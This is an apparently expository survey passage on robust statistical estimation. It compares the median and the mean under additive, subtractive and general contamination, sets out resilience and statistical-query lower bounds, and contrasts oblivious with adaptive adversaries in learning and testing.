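| Contamination at level 0.1 | Largest shift of the median | Resulting error in total variation | Largest shift of the mean |
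| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 0.140 | 0.056 | unlimited |
| Subtractive | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.195 |
| General | 0.253 | 0.101 | unlimited |

For small η, the median moves by about 1.25η under addition or removal and by about 2.5η under general contamination.

No estimator can guarantee a smaller error than the median, even with unlimited data. Normal distributions with means −a and a are 2Φ(a) − 1 apart, and the adversary can make them look identical if this distance is at most η/(1 − η), η or 2η, depending on the model. The largest such a solves the same equation as the median's shift m in each of the three cases, and any estimate misses one of the two means by at least a. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* contains this argument for additive and general contamination at small η. (It calls the second adversary "subtractive", although that adversary also adds data.)

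Added points can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, but the tail of the clean distribution limits how far removal can move it. The adversary again does the most damage by deleting the lowest fraction η, which raises the mean by φ(z)/(1 − η), where φ is the standard normal density and z is its η-quantile. For η = 0.1, z is −1.28 and the shift is 0.195. At η = 0.01 the shift is 0.027, about 2.1 times that of the median, and at η = 0.001 it is 0.0034, about 2.7 times. The ratio grows like √(log(1/η)) as η shrinks, so the median is the better choice even if the adversary can only remove data.

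### Resilience

Few distributions are exactly normal, and the median and mean of an asymmetric distribution differ even without contamination. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) gave a criterion that covers many more cases. A distribution is (σ, η)-resilient if conditioning on any event of probability at least 1 − η moves its mean by at most σ. The smallest such σ, written σ(η), is the farthest that subtractive contamination at level η can move the mean. For the standard normal distribution, σ(0.1) is 0.195.

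Resilience also lets a learner estimate the mean under general contamination. The learner finds any distribution p′ that is as resilient as the clean distribution p and within η of the observed distribution o, then outputs the mean of p′. Since p and p′ are both within η of o, they are at most 2η apart. Removing at most a 2η fraction of the mass from either one and rescaling therefore gives their normalized overlap. The mean of this overlap is within σ(2η) of both means, so the learner's error is at most 2σ(2η).

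Steinhardt and his co-authors prove a version for added data and finite samples. The learner searches for a resilient subset containing a fraction 1 − η of the points. This subset shares at least a fraction 1 − 2η of all points with the clean set, and the means of both sets must be close to the mean of the shared points. The error is at most 2σ(η/(1 − η)). Checking all subsets takes exponential time, as it did for learning whole distributions.

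For normal data at η = 0.1, the bound for general contamination is 0.70, almost three times the median's 0.253. But the argument doesn't require symmetry or a particular shape, and it works in any number of dimensions.

### Distributions with bounded variance

The class of all distributions with variance at most 1 is not learnable in total variation, because it contains shrunken copies of the uniform distributions on large unknown sets. Its members' means can still be estimated, and resilience gives the rate. Suppose removal at level η moves the mean by m. The removed part must then lie, on average, (1 − η)m/η on the other side of the clean mean. The two parts together contribute at least

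η · ((1 − η)m/η)² + (1 − η)m² = (1 − η)m²/η

to the variance. Since the variance is at most 1, m is at most √(η/(1 − η)).

This rate is the best possible up to a constant. Two distributions with variance 1 show why. Both equal 0 with probability 1 − t, and otherwise one equals b and the other −b. The distance between them is t, and their means are ±√(t/(1 − t)). If t is the largest distance the adversary can hide, any estimate of the mean is off by at least √(t/(1 − t)) for one of them. The University of Washington lecture uses a similar pair, in which one distribution always equals 0, to prove that an error of order √η is unavoidable under addition.

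| Contamination at level 0.1, variance at most 1 | Error that no estimator can avoid | Error that an estimator can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Subtractive | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under removal the two numbers are equal, and the sample mean achieves them. In all three models the error is of order √η, so halving it requires reducing the contamination to a quarter of its original level.

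Distributions with thinner tails are more resilient. If the k-th moments are bounded, Steinhardt and colleagues obtain an error of order η^(1 − 1/k), which is √η for k = 2 and approaches η as k grows. For sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the error is of order η√(log(1/η)).

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* shows that this last rate is unavoidable even in one dimension and under addition alone. Cutting the top tenth off a standard normal distribution lowers its mean to −0.195, and cutting off the bottom tenth instead raises it to 0.195. In either case, added data can restore the missing tail, so the learner sees the same standard normal distribution. Every estimator is therefore off by at least 0.195 for one of the two, while the median's error is at most 0.140 when the clean data are normal. The rate of order η depends on knowing that the clean data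 are symmetric.

### Why efficient algorithms watch the variance

When the clean data is normal in d dimensions with unknown mean and identity covariance, taking the median of each coordinate no longer works well. If a tenth of the data is contamination that lies far out in every coordinate, each median moves by 0.140. In 100 dimensions the estimate is then 1.4 away from the true mean, which is a total variation error of 0.52.

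Tukey's median for many dimensions avoids this problem because it is a point close to the median in every direction at once. Its error is of order η, and it needs only on the order of d/η² draws. But nobody knows an efficient way to find such a point in general, since the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d.

Efficient algorithms instead look for directions in which the data have the wrong variance. Suppose contamination moves the observed mean by m in some direction, and let s² be the observed variance in that direction. Under addition, the foreign data must have a mean of m/η to produce this shift, so their average square is at least m²/η². Since they make up a fraction η of the data,

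s² ≥ 1 − η + m²/η − m².

Under removal, the missing data must be equally extreme, and their absence lowers the variance:

s² ≤ 1/(1 − η) − m²/η.

For example, a shift of 5η raises the variance by about 24η in the first case and lowers it by about 24η in the second, and either change is detectable with a large enough sample.

For additive contamination, the algorithm in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* first finds the directions in which the variance is too large. If there are more than on the order of log(1/η) of them, the added points are unusually far from the center when their distances in all these directions are combined, and the algorithm discards points that are too far out. Once only a few such directions are left, it uses medians along a fine grid of directions in the subspace they span, and the sample mean everywhere else. The size of the grid is exponential in the dimension of the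 subspace, but this is only polynomial in 1/η. For small η, the total variation error can be brought arbitrarily close to 0.71η, and no algorithm can do better than about 0.5η.

Under general contamination, the drop in variance from removing data can cancel the rise from adding it. An adversary at level 0.1 can take the lowest tenth of the data in some direction and move it all to 2.19. This raises the mean in that direction by 0.395 but leaves the variance at 1. Addition alone could not move the mean this far without raising the variance to at least 2.3.

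Removing a fraction η of the clean data can lower the variance by order η log(1/η), so a variance test cannot detect additions that raise it by the same amount. These additions can shift the mean by m, where the added variance m²/η is of order η log(1/η), so m is of order η√(log(1/η)). The known algorithms that run in time polynomial in both d and 1/η have error of this order. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023), the approach behind many of them cannot do better even when the adversary only adds data, so reaching error of order η in that case required a different method.

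### The lower bound for statistical queries

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the extra factor under general contamination. The result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which work without access to individual draws. Such an algorithm submits a function f with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of f over the data distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Answering a query from a real sample takes on the order of 1/τ² draws. Most known methods for this kind of problem, including those based on variances and higher moments, can be carried out with such queries.

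The adversary in the proof starts from a normal distribution whose mean lies slightly away from 0 in a hidden direction. By adding and removing data, it makes the first k moments in that direction equal to those of a standard normal distribution, where k is of order log^(1/4)(1/η). In all perpendicular directions, the data are exactly standard normal. Since d-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and an algorithm can't identify the hidden one from low moments, a statistical-query algorithm that achieves error of order η needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance below d^(−c·log^(1/4)(1/η)) for some constant c > 0.

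This theorem needs no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it applies only to statistical-query algorithms. It does not rule out a fast algorithm that computes with the individual draws, as one does when solving a system of linear equations. It also does not rule out learning from few draws, since slow statistical-query algorithms reach error of order η with a nearly optimal number.

The lower bound also grows slowly. The same paper gives an algorithm with error of order η whose running time is d raised to a power of order √(log(1/η)), which is polynomial in d for any fixed η. For η = 0.01, √(ln(1/η)) is about 2.1, and the running time becomes prohibitive only as η tends to 0.

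Other computational gaps exist even under additive contamination. If only k of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero, on the order of k log d draws are enough to estimate it to a fixed accuracy, but efficient statistical-query algorithms need nearly k². *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm with error of order η in this setting, using about k²/η² draws, up to logarithmic factors.

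There is no such gap for distributions with bounded variance. Steinhardt et al. give a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is of the best possible order, √η, when the contaminated fraction η is at most a quarter.

### Removal alone is computationally easy

Neither the algorithm for addition nor the lower bound for general contamination covers removal alone. The variance inequality shows that removal belongs with addition. Suppose the adversary can only remove data, and the learner computes the principal axes of its sample. In any direction with observed variance at least 1 − 3η, the inequality gives

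m² ≤ η(1/(1 − η) − 1 + 3η),

so the sample mean is off by at most about 2η.

Only a few axes can have a lower variance. If k of them do, the squared length of the removed data along these axes must average about 4k, compared with k for the clean data. The squared length of a normal vector is rarely far from its average when k is large, so a fraction η of the data can be this extreme only if k is at most on the order of log(1/η). For η = 0.01, k is at most 7. In this small subspace, the learner can again use medians along a grid of directions, and each median is off by at most about 1.25η. The total error is of order η, the running time is polynomial in d and 1/η, and on the order of d/η² draws are enough. The combination of removal and addition is therefore what makes general contamination hard for efficient algorithms.

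### When every record has a chance to survive

Unrestricted removal can delete some values with certainty. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, a paper from 2024, introduced a milder model, realizable contamination, in which each record goes missing with a probability that may depend on its value but never exceeds η. The surviving data then satisfy both the additive and the subtractive density condition:

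(1 − η)p(x) ≤ o(x) ≤ p(x)/(1 − η).

Under either condition alone, an error of order η is unavoidable for a normal mean. Under both, the learner can reach any accuracy.

As with confidence intervals at an unknown level, the adversary can make one mean look like another everywhere except in the tails. In this model a deleted record leaves a blank, so the learner knows how many are missing, and deletions can hide a density ratio of at most 1/(1 − η). For η = 0.1, the adversary can make the means 0 and 0.05 look alike only up to the value 2.1, and about 1.7% of the data lies beyond it. For the means 0 and 0.02 the limit is 5.3, and fewer than one value in ten million lies beyond it. The learner can therefore always distinguish two means, but the number of draws it needs grows very quickly as the means get closer.

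*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed at roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) for accuracy ρ and a constant η. Efficient statistical-query algorithms need far more, roughly d^(1/ρ²), and a polynomial-time algorithm nearly achieves this. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) proves a similar lower bound and nearly matches it with an algorithm that works even when most of the data may be missing. The difficulty arises only for accuracies finer than order η. Because the data satisfy the additive condition, the learner can reach coarser accuracies with the efficient algorithm for addition.

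The gap also depends on the task. In linear regression with missing records, Verchand and colleagues nearly reach the best possible error in polynomial time by minimizing a simple convex function.

### Binary product distributions

A binary product distribution describes d independent yes-or-no answers, each with its own probability of yes. If the observed distribution is within η of this class, a learner with unlimited time can achieve error of order η. From 2016 on, the best efficient algorithm had error √η, up to logarithmic factors. *Agnostic Product Mixed State Tomography via Robust Statistics* (Arulandu, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) reduced this to order η log(1/η). For η = 0.001, ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.03 to 0.007.

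The old algorithm controlled the Hellinger distance, which gives extra weight to rare answers. An adversary at level η = 0.01 can raise the probability of one answer from 0 to 0.01. This shifts the distribution by a Hellinger distance of about 0.1, so no learner can guarantee a Hellinger error much below √η.

Summing the absolute differences in the probabilities gives the correct total variation distance for this change, 0.01. But the sum can be far too large when many common answers each differ slightly. For 10,000 answers, each with probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.501 under the other, the sum is 10, although total variation never exceeds 1. A Hellinger-type bound gives about 0.14. Arulandu and colleagues split the answers into two groups, apply the sum to one and the Hellinger-type bound to the other, and show that the best split gives a value close to the true distance. Their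 algorithm searches for outliers that would change the estimate, as measured by this value. It needs on the order of d²/ε² draws, up to logarithmic factors, for an additional error of ε.

They also prove that efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot improve on an error of order η log(1/η)/log log(1/η). Requiring efficiency therefore increases the error by a larger factor than it does for normal distributions, where the factor is only √(log(1/η)). As with normal distributions, the adversary in the proof both adds and removes data, so the bound does not rule out a better efficient learner when the adversary can only add or only remove data.

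## What changes when the adversary sees the sample before altering it?

Every adversary so far has been oblivious, meaning that it changes the distribution and the learner then draws independent records from the changed version. An adaptive adversary reads the whole sample before deciding what to add or remove.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example where seeing the sample first matters. Suppose a test accepts a long sequence of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can bias the coin a little, but the test still accepts about one sequence in a hundred. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change the results of at most 50 tosses so that the test always accepts.

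An adaptive adversary can also imitate an oblivious one by making the same changes record by record, apart from small random variation in how many records it alters. Removal can therefore make a learnable class unlearnable in the adaptive setting too. For addition, Ben-David and colleagues left open whether their guarantee carries over to the adaptive setting, and Lechner and colleagues proved that it does not.

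### Adaptive adversaries and their budgets

Lechner and colleagues describe an adversary as a function V, possibly randomized, that turns a clean sample S of m draws from p into the sample V(S) that the learner sees. An additive adversary may only add records, and a subtractive one may only delete them. The adversary has budget η if it adds or deletes at most ηm records. With a budget of 0.1, an additive adversary can turn 100 clean records into 110, so the added records make up 1/11 of the learner's sample.

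A class C is adaptively additively α-robustly learnable if there are a learner A and a function n(ε, δ) such that, for every p in C, every additive adversary V with budget η and every m ≥ n(ε, δ),

TV(A(V(S)), p) ≤ αη + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition for removal is the same, with subtractive adversaries in place of additive ones. The learner commits to its method first, so the adversary can tailor its changes to that method. The target is always the clean distribution p. There is no observed distribution to use as a target, because the records in the altered sample V(S) need not be independent draws from any distribution.

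The hard example is again the indicator class, in which a rare indicator identifies each member's finite set of numbers. Like every learnable class, it has a learner with error 2η + ε under oblivious addition. Under adaptive addition, if g grows faster than linearly, no learner achieves error αη + ε for any finite α.

### Confusing the learner

The proof compares one member p of the class with a member q picked at random from many others. An adversary confuses the class if every possible q is more than γ away from p and yet the distributions of the altered samples from p and from the random q are within ζ of each other.

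No output can be within γ/2 of both p and q. Suppose that when p is the true distribution, the learner's output is within γ/2 of p with probability s. When the random q is the true distribution, the learner's input has nearly the same distribution as before, so its output is still within γ/2 of p, and therefore more than γ/2 from q, with probability at least s − ζ. The two failure probabilities add up to at least 1 − ζ, so the learner fails with probability at least (1 − ζ)/2 for at least one member of the class. If γ/2 is larger than αη + ε, the class is not α-robustly learnable.

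It is essential that q is random, because the learner then has to distinguish p from an enormous number of alternatives at once.

### Deleting the indicators

With g(t) = t² and j = 1000, each member assigns probability 0.999 to the common point and one in a million to its indicator, and spreads the remaining 0.001 or so over its set. Let p be the member with a huge set B, and q the member whose set B′ is a random subset of B. We choose B′ much smaller than B but still far larger than the sample, so p and q are almost 0.001 apart.

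A subtractive adversary deletes every indicator and uses the rest of its budget to delete randomly chosen records. Copies of the common point and some numbers from B remain. If no number occurs twice, the numbers in both cases look like a random selection of distinct members of B. This holds for q because B′ is itself a random subset of B.

Only a repeated number could reveal the difference. By the birthday paradox, repeats tend to appear after about √N draws from N equally likely numbers. But the class contains every finite set, so the adversary can use sets large enough that √N far exceeds the sample size. For example, a thousand draws from a billion numbers have only about a 0.0005 probability of containing a repeat.

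The adversary's budget has to cover the indicators in the sample. Lechner and colleagues set it at 32 times the indicator's probability, here 32 in a million, so the indicators exceed it with probability at most 1/32. When repeats are equally rare, ζ is at most 1/8. For any learner, there is then some member on which it is wrong by almost 0.0005 with probability at least 7/16, which rules out every α up to 15. In large samples the indicator's share is very close to one in a million, so a budget just above that is enough. The same members then rule out every α up to nearly 500. To rule out a larger α, the adversary uses a larger j.

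### Turning deletion into addition

An additive adversary can't delete the indicators, but it can make the two samples just as hard to tell apart by adding to each the indicators found in the other. Let X be the indicator of p, Y the indicator of q, and 0 the common point.

| | Sample from p | Sample from q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0, 0, 0, 17, 42, X | 0, 0, 0, 17, 42, Y |
| After deletion | 0, 0, 0, 17, 42 | 0, 0, 0, 17, 42 |
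| After addition | 0, 0, 0, 17, 42, X, Y | 0, 0, 0, 17, 42, X, Y |

Real samples from p and q rarely match this neatly, so the adversary uses the deletion strategy as a guide. Facing a sample S from p, it takes these steps:

1. Work out which records the deletion strategy would leave. Call them the core.
2. Draw an imaginary sample from a random q, conditional on the deletion strategy reducing that sample to the same core.
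3. Add to S the records of the imaginary sample that are not in the core.

If q is true, the adversary does the same with an imaginary sample from p. In both cases the learner sees a core, plus the records that p and q would each have added to it. Only the distribution of the core can differ, and by assumption it differs by at most ζ. The adversary adds as many records as the deletion strategy would have removed, so its budget is the same.

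For the indicator class, the second step matters most. If the sample contains 17 and 42, the adversary picks a set B′ that contains both and plants its indicator. An oblivious adversary has to choose B′ before the sample is drawn. Since B′ is a tiny part of B, nearly all the numbers drawn from B would lie outside B′, and the learner could tell that the indicator was false.

### The step that fails in the oblivious proof

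The learner for oblivious addition runs a clean-data learner on every subset of one part of the sample and uses the other part to choose among the resulting candidates. The candidates still include a good one when the adversary is adaptive, because the learner splits the sample at random after the adversary has acted, so the clean records in the first part are still independent draws from p.

The selection step fails, because the false indicators in the first part depend on the clean records in the second.

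In the example, the list contains both p and the false member with the set B′. The Scheffé set of these two consists of the numbers in B that are not in B′, together with the true indicator, and has probability almost 0.001 under p. But the adversary chose B′ to contain every number in the sample, so clean records fall in the Scheffé set only when the true indicator occurs, about once in a million. More data do not correct this error, because the adversary can choose a B′ that fits any amount of data.

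The problem does not arise if the learner fixes its candidates in advance. Suppose the class either has a finite cover at every accuracy or is countable with Yatracos sets of finite VC dimension. Then the clean frequencies of all the relevant events are accurate at once, and an adversary with budget η can shift each of them by at most η, even after seeing the sample. The argument for the minimum-distance rule then gives an error of at most 2η + ε for the clean target, under both adaptive addition and adaptive removal. The kind of failure that Lechner and colleagues found therefore cannot occur for normal distributions with known variance.

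### One adversary for every learner

The additive strategy above depends on whether p or q is the true distribution, because it adds records from the other one. Lechner and colleagues also construct a single additive adversary that works in both cases and defeats every learner. It picks a whole number u between 0 and k at random, then adds u sets of records like those p would produce and k − u sets like those q would produce.

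Together with the original records, the sample then contains u + 1 sets of p's kind if p is true and u if q is true. The learner would have to distinguish a random number between 1 and k + 1 from one between 0 and k, and these distributions are only 1/(k + 1) apart. This requires a budget k times as large. With k = 2, the altered samples are at most 1/8 + 1/3 = 11/24 apart, so every learner still fails for some member with probability at least 13/48, or about 27%.

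Learning can remain impossible even under a weaker guarantee. For every continuous increasing function f with f(0) = 0, Lechner and colleagues find a learnable class for which no learner achieves error f(η) + ε against adaptive addition or adaptive removal.

Under adaptive removal, as under oblivious removal, the achievable error for any one class tends to 0 with η. Under adaptive addition, n records picked at random from a much larger sample are all clean with probability at least 1 − nη, whatever the adversary has seen. This subsampling also protects against much larger budgets if the domain is not too large.

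### What subsampling can do

Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling can neutralize an adaptive additive adversary on any finite domain. Take an algorithm that uses n draws and works against oblivious addition. Collect M records, let the adversary add to them, and run the algorithm on n of the resulting records picked at random. If the domain has K outcomes and M is on the order of

n⁴ log K / ξ²,

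the adaptive adversary can raise or lower the probability of any result by at most ξ more than an oblivious one could.

The proof limits how many collections of added records need to be considered. A subsample of n records will rarely contain the same added record twice, so a large collection of added records has nearly the same effect as copies of about n²/ξ records drawn from it. On a domain of K elements, there are only K^(n²/ξ) of these smaller collections. For each one, the chance that the clean sample makes it unusually harmful falls exponentially with M, so when M is large enough, with high probability none of them is unusually harmful. The argument fails on an infinite domain because there are infinitely many collections.

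Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every standard kind of contamination. The difficulty is that an adaptive adversary can make records depend on each other. For example, an adversary that may change half of a set of fair coin tosses can change every toss that shows the rarer side, so that the learner sees all heads or all tails with equal probability. An oblivious adversary can produce exactly the same data by tossing a coin of its own to choose between an all-heads and an all-tails distribution, although no single biased coin would produce it. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, such a random choice among oblivious adversaries can always imitate an adaptive one. A learner that withstands each oblivious adversary also withstands a random choice among them.

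The sample size is on the order of n⁴(ln D)²/ξ⁴, where D is the number of outcomes the adversary can turn a given record into, including the record itself. An additive adversary can put any outcome in an open place, so D is about the size of the domain. A subtractive adversary can only keep or delete a record, so D is 2 even if the domain is infinite.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

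The reductions give no guarantee against adaptive addition for the indicator class, because its domain is infinite. Blanc and colleagues remark that a domain is in effect finite, since any algorithm reads only finitely many digits of each record. That does not help here, because the sample size must be the same for all members of the class, and the number of digits needed to write their indicators has no upper limit.

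Restricting the sets to numbers up to some N makes the domain finite, but then the reduction is of little use. There are about 2^N possible sets, each with its own indicator, so log K is at least proportional to N. The reduction therefore needs so many records that the learner would see nearly every number in the unknown set anyway.

Subsampling cannot avoid some dependence on the domain size. Blanc and colleagues consider records that are long strings of plus and minus signs, and an algorithm that accepts if every string in its subsample agrees unusually well with another. A fresh random string almost never agrees well with strings fixed in advance, so an oblivious adversary cannot make the algorithm accept. An adaptive adversary can take groups of clean strings and add, for each group, the string formed by the majority sign at each position, which agrees unusually well with every member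 of the group. To stop this attack, M must exceed about n log K/(log n)². This example shows only that subsampling can fail, while the indicator class shows that every method can fail.

For removal, Blanc and Valiant's result holds on every domain, so the same classes are learnable whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. A learner that withstands oblivious removal also withstands adaptive removal when run on a random subsample, with the same error factor for the clean target.

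| | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | every learnable class is robustly learnable | some learnable classes are not |
| Removal | some learnable classes are not robustly learnable | exactly the same classes fail |

Even when an adversary can only remove records, the learner may need many more of them if the adversary sees the sample first. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating the size of an unknown set from uniform draws. If the set contains a million numbers, repeats become common after a little over a thousand draws, and the learner can estimate the set's size from when they appear. This estimate remains accurate to within a constant factor even if an oblivious adversary removes half of the distribution. But an adaptive adversary can delete the repeats. In 100,000 draws from a million numbers, only about 9,500 records share their number with another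 record, far fewer than the half of the sample it may remove. The remaining numbers are then all different, whatever the size of the set. For a set of N numbers, the task takes on the order of √N draws against an oblivious adversary and, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of N against an adaptive one.

Statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages of the data, do not need subsampling. Blanc and colleagues proved that such an algorithm, given enough data, withstands an adaptive adversary whenever it withstands the corresponding oblivious one. Every algorithm they knew of with a proven guarantee against adversarial contamination could be put in this form.

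### Testing whether a mean is zero

Adaptivity can also increase the amount of data needed for a standard problem. In Gaussian mean testing, the learner receives d-dimensional normal data with identity covariance and must decide whether the mean is 0 or at least a distance r from 0. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, determined how many data points this takes against an oblivious adversary, which chooses the values of a fraction η of them in advance. The number for adaptive adversaries follows from earlier work by Narayanan.

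The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The examples are for d = 10⁸, r = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

| Task | Draws needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test, clean data | √d/r² | 1 million |
| Test, oblivious adversary | the largest of √d/r², dη³/r⁴ and min(d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/r^(8/3), dη/r²) | 4.6 million |
| Test, adaptive adversary | the larger of √d/r² and dη²/r⁴ | 100 million |
| Estimate the mean to within r, either adversary | d/r² | 10 billion |

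A rough calculation explains the adaptive rate. The natural test adds up all n vectors and checks whether the squared length of the sum is too large. A mean at distance r from 0 adds about n²r² to this squared length. If the mean is 0, the sum of the clean vectors has length about √(nd) and points in a random direction. The inner product of a fresh clean vector with this sum is typically about √(nd) in size, with either sign equally likely. An adaptive adversary knows the direction of the sum, so it can add ηn vectors whose inner products with the sum are all positive and no larger than usual. Together they add about ηn√(nd) to the squared length. The signal n²r² exceeds this only if n is larger than dη²/r⁴. An oblivious adversary does not know the direction, so it cannot align its vectors with the sum.

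Canonne and colleagues show that the adaptive lower bound holds even if the adversary may only add records, so the extra difficulty does not come from choosing which clean records disappear. Keeping the clean data secret can therefore be a partial defense against poisoning. However, the benefit of secrecy seems to disappear for efficient algorithms. A quadratic-time test nearly matches the adaptive rate. A lower bound for low-degree algorithms, a broad class of efficient methods, suggests that no efficient test can do better even when the foreign records are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

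### Testing between two known distributions

When the learner knows both candidate distributions p and q, adaptivity makes much less difference. Write n_obl(η) and n_ad(η) for the sample sizes against oblivious and adaptive adversaries of the same kind. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved for addition, removal and general contamination that, for example,

n_obl(0.99η) ≲ n_ad(η) ≲ n_obl(1.01η),

where ≲ again means "at most a constant times". Any other small margin can replace the 1%, with different constants.

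The clipped likelihood-ratio test adds up a score for each record, so the most harmful change to a record depends on that record and not on coincidences among the others. For example, a subtractive adversary that wants to hide p deletes the records that favour p most. An oblivious adversary can plan the same deletions in advance, and in a large sample the two adversaries delete nearly the same share of records of each kind. The 1% margin covers the random variation in these shares.

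The margin matters only near the critical levels where the sample size jumps. Away from these levels, an adversary gains almost nothing from seeing the sample when there are only two candidates. It gains a lot in the indicator class because it can use the sample to choose which of infinitely many false members to imitate.
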